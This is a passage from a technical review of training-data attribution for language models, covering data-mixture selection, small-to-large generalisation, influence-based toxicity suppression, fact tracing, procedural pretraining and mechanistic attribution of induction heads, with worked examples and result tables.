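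A method can also choose mixtures without estimating influence. In *REGMIX-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) train 128 or 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fit a regression model to their loss curves. Given the current step and loss, the regression predicts which mixture will lower the loss most in the next interval. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with five mixture changes averaged between 47.9 and 48.4 on 13 tasks, compared with 47.4 for RegMix's fixed mixture. They trained each large model with a single random seed, but all 26 configurations they tried beat RegMix.

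Changing the mixture during training can apparently beat RegMix without influence scores, which complicates the case for TiKMiX. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly, and they think a fair comparison is difficult because the datasets, domains and benchmarks differ.

### From small models to large ones

DoGE and RegMix-D assume that data which helps a small model will also help a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as ArXiv or Wikipedia, and four from data selection methods. They compared the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, whose training computation differed 175-fold.

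Across the ten datasets, the small model's loss explained 99% of the variation in the large model's loss on C4, a collection of web text. It explained 89% on the Pile and 65% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Small models could be informative even when their answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the large model, were less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

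These results justify using small models to compare very different datasets. Training on only ArXiv or only Wikipedia changes the loss a great deal, so the comparison may be a poor guide to the effect of adding a few per cent more of either to a mixture. When Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from small models to select training texts for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to decline once the small model used only about a quarter of the larger model's training computation.

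TiKMiX also found that models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters differed in which data helped them most, even when trained on the same data. This can be compatible with the high correlations between final losses, because datasets can rank alike by final loss for two models that benefited from different text during training. The length of the run also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests on all seven SlimPajama sources, DoGE weights from shortened runs gave a perplexity of 32.3 on the full run, worse than the 26.4 from equal weights.

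### Why a better mixture doesn't settle past credit

After two steps of the worked example, $w$ is 5.76 and the test gradient is −4.24. The gradient alignment is 26.5 for a B example and 9.5 for an A example, so by these scores a B example should lower the test loss more. Replacing one of the three A examples in the next step with a B example does lower the test loss further, to 3.24 instead of 4.33.

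Suppose another run had reached $w = 5.76$ from the same start by training only on B. Under plain gradient descent, the scores would be the same, and so would the benefit of using more B. But A's past contribution would be zero instead of 26.70, and B's would be 41.01 instead of 14.31. We can't tell these histories apart from the success of the new mixture, because that depends only on the current value of $w$.

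A better mixture is only a coarse test, even of the current scores. It may not reveal that every score is twice as large as it should be, because doubling them all leaves the ranking of the sources unchanged, and methods like DoGE can adjust the size of their updates to compensate. TiKMiX also changes the weights of 26 domains at once, so a few accurate scores could produce the whole improvement even if others were wrong. Changing one domain at a time would test the individual scores but require many more runs.

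An account of past contribution can be correct even if acting on it makes the mixture worse. After five steps of the worked example, A's correct accounting total is 29.94, compared with 18.62 for B. A developer who replaced the B example with a fourth A example because of that total would raise the test loss in the next step, since A's contribution is negative from then on.

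## What the scores do not say about what was learned

Suppose the loss on held-out mathematics falls by 8 points, and an accounting score attributes 2 of them to ArXiv. The ArXiv text might have taught the model to do algebra, or only to expect a dollar sign before a formula, and either would lower the loss. Concluding that the model learned mathematics from ArXiv therefore requires evidence about which ability improved and how the model acquired it.

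### One loss, many skills

Test loss is an average over tokens, so unrelated improvements all lower the same number, which can hide what the model has learned. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, which requires adding the digits in each position and carrying a one when a sum reaches ten. They grouped the output tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digit positions fairly well, but no group consisted of more than 51% carries, so even a separate loss curve for every token would not have revealed that the model had learned to carry.

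The team found the skill by splitting each change in loss by direction in parameter space. For perpendicular directions $b$ of length one, the first-order change at a step is

$$\sum_b \big(b \cdot \nabla L(w_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (w_{t+1} - w_t)\big)$$

The researchers used directions in which the training loss has high curvature and added a second-order correction. When they grouped arithmetic tokens by their loss curves along single directions, 97% of the tokens in the best group were carries. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, many directions matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. These grammatical labels are less certain than the arithmetic result because they depend partly on how the researchers read the examples.

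Source scores could use the same method. A first-order accounting score is a dot product, so it divides by direction too:

$$c_s(t) = \eta_t \sum_b \big(b \cdot \nabla L\big) \sum_{z \in B_t \cap s} \big(b \cdot \nabla \ell(z)\big)$$

Splitting the change in loss among directions in parameter space is exact if the directions span the whole space. It could show whether ArXiv and GitHub lowered the loss through the same changes to the model or through different ones. But Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the curvature calculations and frequent checkpoints to be obstacles for larger models, and researchers would still have to work out what each direction does.

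### Choosing the test set

A simpler remedy is to use a test set that isolates the ability in question. Wang and colleagues used In-Run Data Shapley to score a training text against test texts that resembled it to different degrees. The training text still contributed significantly when the test text was a complete rewrite that shared only its topic. They conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even for outputs that don't closely resemble their work.

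This is good evidence that the contribution was more than memorised wording. It is weaker evidence that the model learned the content, because a rewrite on the same topic probably shares much of the original's vocabulary. Learning which words go with a topic would also lower the loss.

Most test sets measure other abilities along with the target one. A proof, for example, also contains ordinary English, punctuation and markup. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* showed with four held-out topics that changing the test set can change the ranking of the training data. Subtracting a source's score on a control set, such as papers with the same markup but no proofs, removes some of the other abilities' effect on the score. The subtraction removes only what the two sets share, so it works best when they differ in little besides the target ability.

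Benchmarks do not fully solve this problem either. Matlin and colleagues point out that a benchmark score measures only one aspect of a capability, and that it provides little signal for attribution while a model performs near chance.

### Tracing toxic text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these problems in *IF-GUIDE* when they tried to find the training data responsible for toxic output. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a web corpus, and used toxic continuations of prompts from a standard benchmark as their test set. They ranked every training document by its influence on the probability of those continuations, deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained from scratch.

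Deleting up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents cut it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. The documents selected using the scores evidently contained a lot of useful text.

High-scoring documents often contained many commas and words like "the", which are as common in toxic text as in any other. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic continuations. They also scored tokens instead of documents. With $L_{\text{tox}}$ and $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the losses on the two sets of continuations, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

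$$S_{ij} = \big(\nabla L_{\text{tox}} - \nabla L_{\text{safe}}\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x_{ij})$$

A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so opposing effects can cancel. If 20 toxic tokens score 5 each and 1,980 ordinary tokens score −0.05 each, the document scores only 1. Far more effects can cancel in the score for a whole source, because it covers millions of documents.

Choosing tokens by score alone worked poorly, partly because stray tokens in harmless documents can score high by accident. The team instead favoured documents with many tokens in the top 1%, added the tokens immediately next to each chosen one, and stopped once they had selected 2% of all tokens. They kept these tokens in the training data but reversed the sign of their loss term, which penalised the model for predicting them.

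To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest rating from an automatic classifier, and averaged over prompts:

| Training | Toxicity, 160M model | Perplexity, 160M model | Toxicity, 1B model | Perplexity, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.557 | 25.84 | 0.585 | 18.74 |
| Toxic examples replaced, using a classifier | 0.339 | 25.63 | 0.375 | 18.58 |
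| Token scores with suppression | 0.101 | 26.77 | 0.118 | 22.22 |

Suppression cut toxicity about fivefold in both models, though it raised the larger model's perplexity by 19%. Implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, fell only about 2.2-fold in the larger model.

The result shows that the chosen tokens were useful for controlling toxicity. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better attribution, because the team changed both the scores and the intervention. Deleting a document only removes it from the training data, whereas the penalty trains the model to avoid certain words. The classifier filter also did better than deleting half the documents by influence, but it had an advantage because the same classifier rated the results.

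The model may have learned toxic language even though its measured toxicity fell. Coalson and colleagues looked at the next-token predictions implied by each layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. With suppression, the average probability of toxic tokens did not exceed 0.004 at any layer, while in the ordinary model it rose sharply from around the tenth layer. They take this as evidence that the suppressed model does not represent toxic concepts. But they also found a direction in its final-layer activations that distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts, and reversing that direction raised measured toxicity to the maximum of 1.0. The suppressed model had apparently learned enough about toxic text to avoid it, and the same knowledge could still be used to produce it.

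Cancellation doesn't make a source's total score wrong. If half of a source lowers the loss by 6 and the other half raises it by 5, the source did lower the loss by 1. Lee and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a cumulative score may stay accurate when effects from different stages cancel. But a claim about what the model learned requires breaking the total down, which additive scores allow.

### Passages that state a fact

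Facts seem easier to trace than toxicity, because a passage either states a fact or does not. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages. They searched the entire corpus for passages relevant to 5,415 facts and compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, the word-matching method mentioned earlier.

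At least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact in 51.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for BM25. But when the finished model was trained for one step on each retrieved passage separately, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. The passages that affected the model most were often not the ones that stated the fact.

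Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model make a good guess. For the origin of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was a biography of a professor also named Alemayehu. A model can learn from such text which names and places tend to go together. About 62% of TrackStar's passages at least partly matched the name of the answer. Some of the others were irrelevant, so part of the gap is due to errors in the method.

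Passages that state a fact may have taught it to the model even if they score low on the one-step test, because the test measures what a passage can add to the finished model. If the model learned the fact early from such passages, another one may add little. Chang and colleagues suggest this saturation as one reason why fewer influential passages stated the most common facts. An accounting score that followed the whole run could credit the early passages, but it would also credit every other passage that made the answer more likely.

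The best defense of influence scores is that the gap narrows as models improve. The passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the facts more often for larger models and later in training. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. But even in the largest model, training on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose from the same collection.

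### Data that prepares a model for other data

An accounting score can be zero even for data that prepares the model for later learning. For example, a model might have two parameters, $u$ and $v$, an output of $uv$, and a test loss of $\frac{1}{2}(10 - uv)^2$. It starts at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, with a loss of 50. Source P then raises $u$ to 3. The output is still zero, so the loss doesn't change and P's score is zero.

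The model then takes one gradient descent step on source Q, whose loss is the same as the test loss, with a learning rate of 0.05. The slope for $v$ is $-10u$, or −30, so $v$ rises to 1.5 and the loss falls to 15.125. Q gets credit for the whole fall of 34.875. Without P, the slope would have been −10, $v$ would have reached only 0.5, and the loss would have ended at 45.125. P's removal effect is therefore 30.

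Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained models briefly on sequences produced by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, before training them on ordinary text. These models needed only 55% as much C4 text to reach the same loss on C4 as models without the procedural training. They needed 67% as much data on a code dataset and 86% as much on a mathematics dataset.

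The artificial sequences contain no English, and the team reset the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token, to random values between the two stages. The loss on English was therefore probably close to that of an untrained model when the second stage began. An accounting score would attribute nearly all of the later fall in loss to C4, even though training on the artificial sequences first reduced the amount of C4 text needed by almost half.

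The trajectory formula, which follows each example's effect to the end of training, is the strongest reply to this objection. In the two-parameter example, it estimates P's removal effect at 33, close to the true 30. Half of that estimate comes from the way $u$ changes the slope for $v$. The approximation behind data value embeddings, the practical version of this approach, leaves out that interaction and gives only 16.5. It can therefore underestimate the effect of preparation, though its estimate here is much closer to the true value than zero would be.

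Training experiments also provide some evidence that early data has lasting effects. Wang and colleagues, who introduced data value embeddings, trained Pythia-410M with a method that chose better batches during training. Choosing batches only during the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement of choosing them throughout. The experiment doesn't show which skills the early text prepared the model to learn.

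### Five kinds of claim

Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions that people often answer with the same attribution scores. Restated as claims, they are:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This data contributed | Attribution estimates for a stated target and counterfactual | Whether the data will be useful in later training |
| This property explains the contribution | Inspection of content, wording and structure, including rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
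| The relationship predicts new outcomes | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in producing them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| This change to the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| The data shapes the model's computation in this way | A separately validated account that links data, representations and behaviour | Whether the account identifies the best data for future training |

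A per-source score is evidence that the source's data contributed. The claim "the model learned algebra from ArXiv" needs much more support, because it also explains the contribution and describes what changed in the model. A developer can still show that a change to the data helps without knowing why, as Coalson and colleagues largely did with toxicity.

Matlin and colleagues also propose a test of whether attribution is useful in practice. Researchers first use attribution on one body of text to find a property that makes text useful, such as a certain kind of worked explanation. They then turn this property into a rule for selecting data and apply it to new text without computing more influence scores. To pass, the rule must beat methods that need less compute, such as selecting by perplexity or with a quality classifier, when total compute is equal.

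The compute budget includes discovering the rule: indexing and scoring the text, running trial removals and training the model. Methods that need less compute get the same budget and can use the remainder to train on more tokens or try more mixtures. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not outperform these methods.

The condition about discovery is demanding but fair, since scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took an estimated 145 hours on one processor in the toxicity study. Using the 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected this way also worked for larger models. But those models trained on the same text with the same marked tokens, which, as Matlin and colleagues note, leaves open whether the selection rule would work on new text or beat a token classifier that needs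 little compute.

Winning the comparison would show that attribution is useful for choosing data, but not that the scores correctly describe what the model learned during training. Scores that did describe this correctly could easily be worse for choosing data than a good quality classifier.

### Testing a claim about learning

Planted data gives the clearest evidence of what a model learned from a source. A researcher could invent a village and add documents to the ArXiv part of the mixture saying that its bridge opened in 1911. They could then train one model on this data and another on the same data with only the year changed to 1934. If each model answers a newly worded question with the year in its training data, it must have learned that year from the planted documents.

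An ability is harder to plant because other text may teach it too. Jiang and colleagues came close by using artificial data with a known structure. Small models trained first on balanced brackets retrieved an item from a long list with 98% accuracy, compared with 10% without that training. Accuracy fell back to the baseline when the team shuffled the tokens in the best-performing sequences, so the structure must have taught the models something useful for the task. Planted data can show what a model is able to learn from certain text, but not where it learned an ordinary fact or skill.

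For ordinary data, the most direct test is to retrain without the source and measure the ability itself as well as the loss. If the ability disappears across several random seeds, the model needed that source, at least with the replacement text used. Adding back only the source's formulas, or only its prose, could then narrow down what mattered. If the ability survives, the original model may still have learned it from the source, while the retrained model learned it from similar text elsewhere, as could happen with two nearly identical web crawls.

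*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* estimates influence through unlearning, which avoids a full retraining run but is a poor substitute for one when the claim is about what a model learned. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which suppressed behaviour came back after training on unrelated facts, and in which unlearning damaged related knowledge. A model can therefore seem to have lost what a source taught it when it has not, or lose an ability that it learned from other sources.

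*Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", adds that tests of a model's outputs cannot prove that a dataset's influence is gone. The influence may remain as a reasoning skill, a stylistic habit, or knowledge that returns when someone rephrases the question. Matlin and colleagues would use unlearning only to screen candidates for retraining.

Research on a model's internal components can connect data to a particular mechanism. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replaced the test loss in the influence formula with a measure $f$ of how well an attention head does its job:

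$$-\nabla_h f^{\top} H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h \ell(z)$$

The subscript $h$ means the derivatives cover only that head's parameters. A positive score predicts that extra weight on text $z$ would strengthen the head. The scores were computed for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The highest-scoring texts included LaTeX, XML and strings of repeated nonsense.

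They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form. Ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring texts, which made up at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those texts made the heads form faster. The same changes to random texts had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier context to predict later tokens rose and fell with the heads. This is much stronger evidence about learning than a loss score, because the prediction concerned a specific mechanism and retraining confirmed it.

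Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads arise from the training data as a whole, while the high-scoring texts mainly affect how quickly they form. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the team added such texts, removed them or left the data unchanged. They also kept developing when the team ignored 95% of the training texts for part of the time the heads were forming. Saying that the model learned induction from LaTeX and XML would therefore overstate the result.

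They also generated artificial text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding it strengthened the induction heads by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes by the end of the period, while the loss on Wikipedia text and the models' recall of facts hardly changed. A score based on that loss would probably not have shown the effect. The head-based score is also incomplete, because it counts only direct effects on the chosen head. Induction heads depend on other heads that track the previous token, and the score leaves out the contribution text makes by training those heads.
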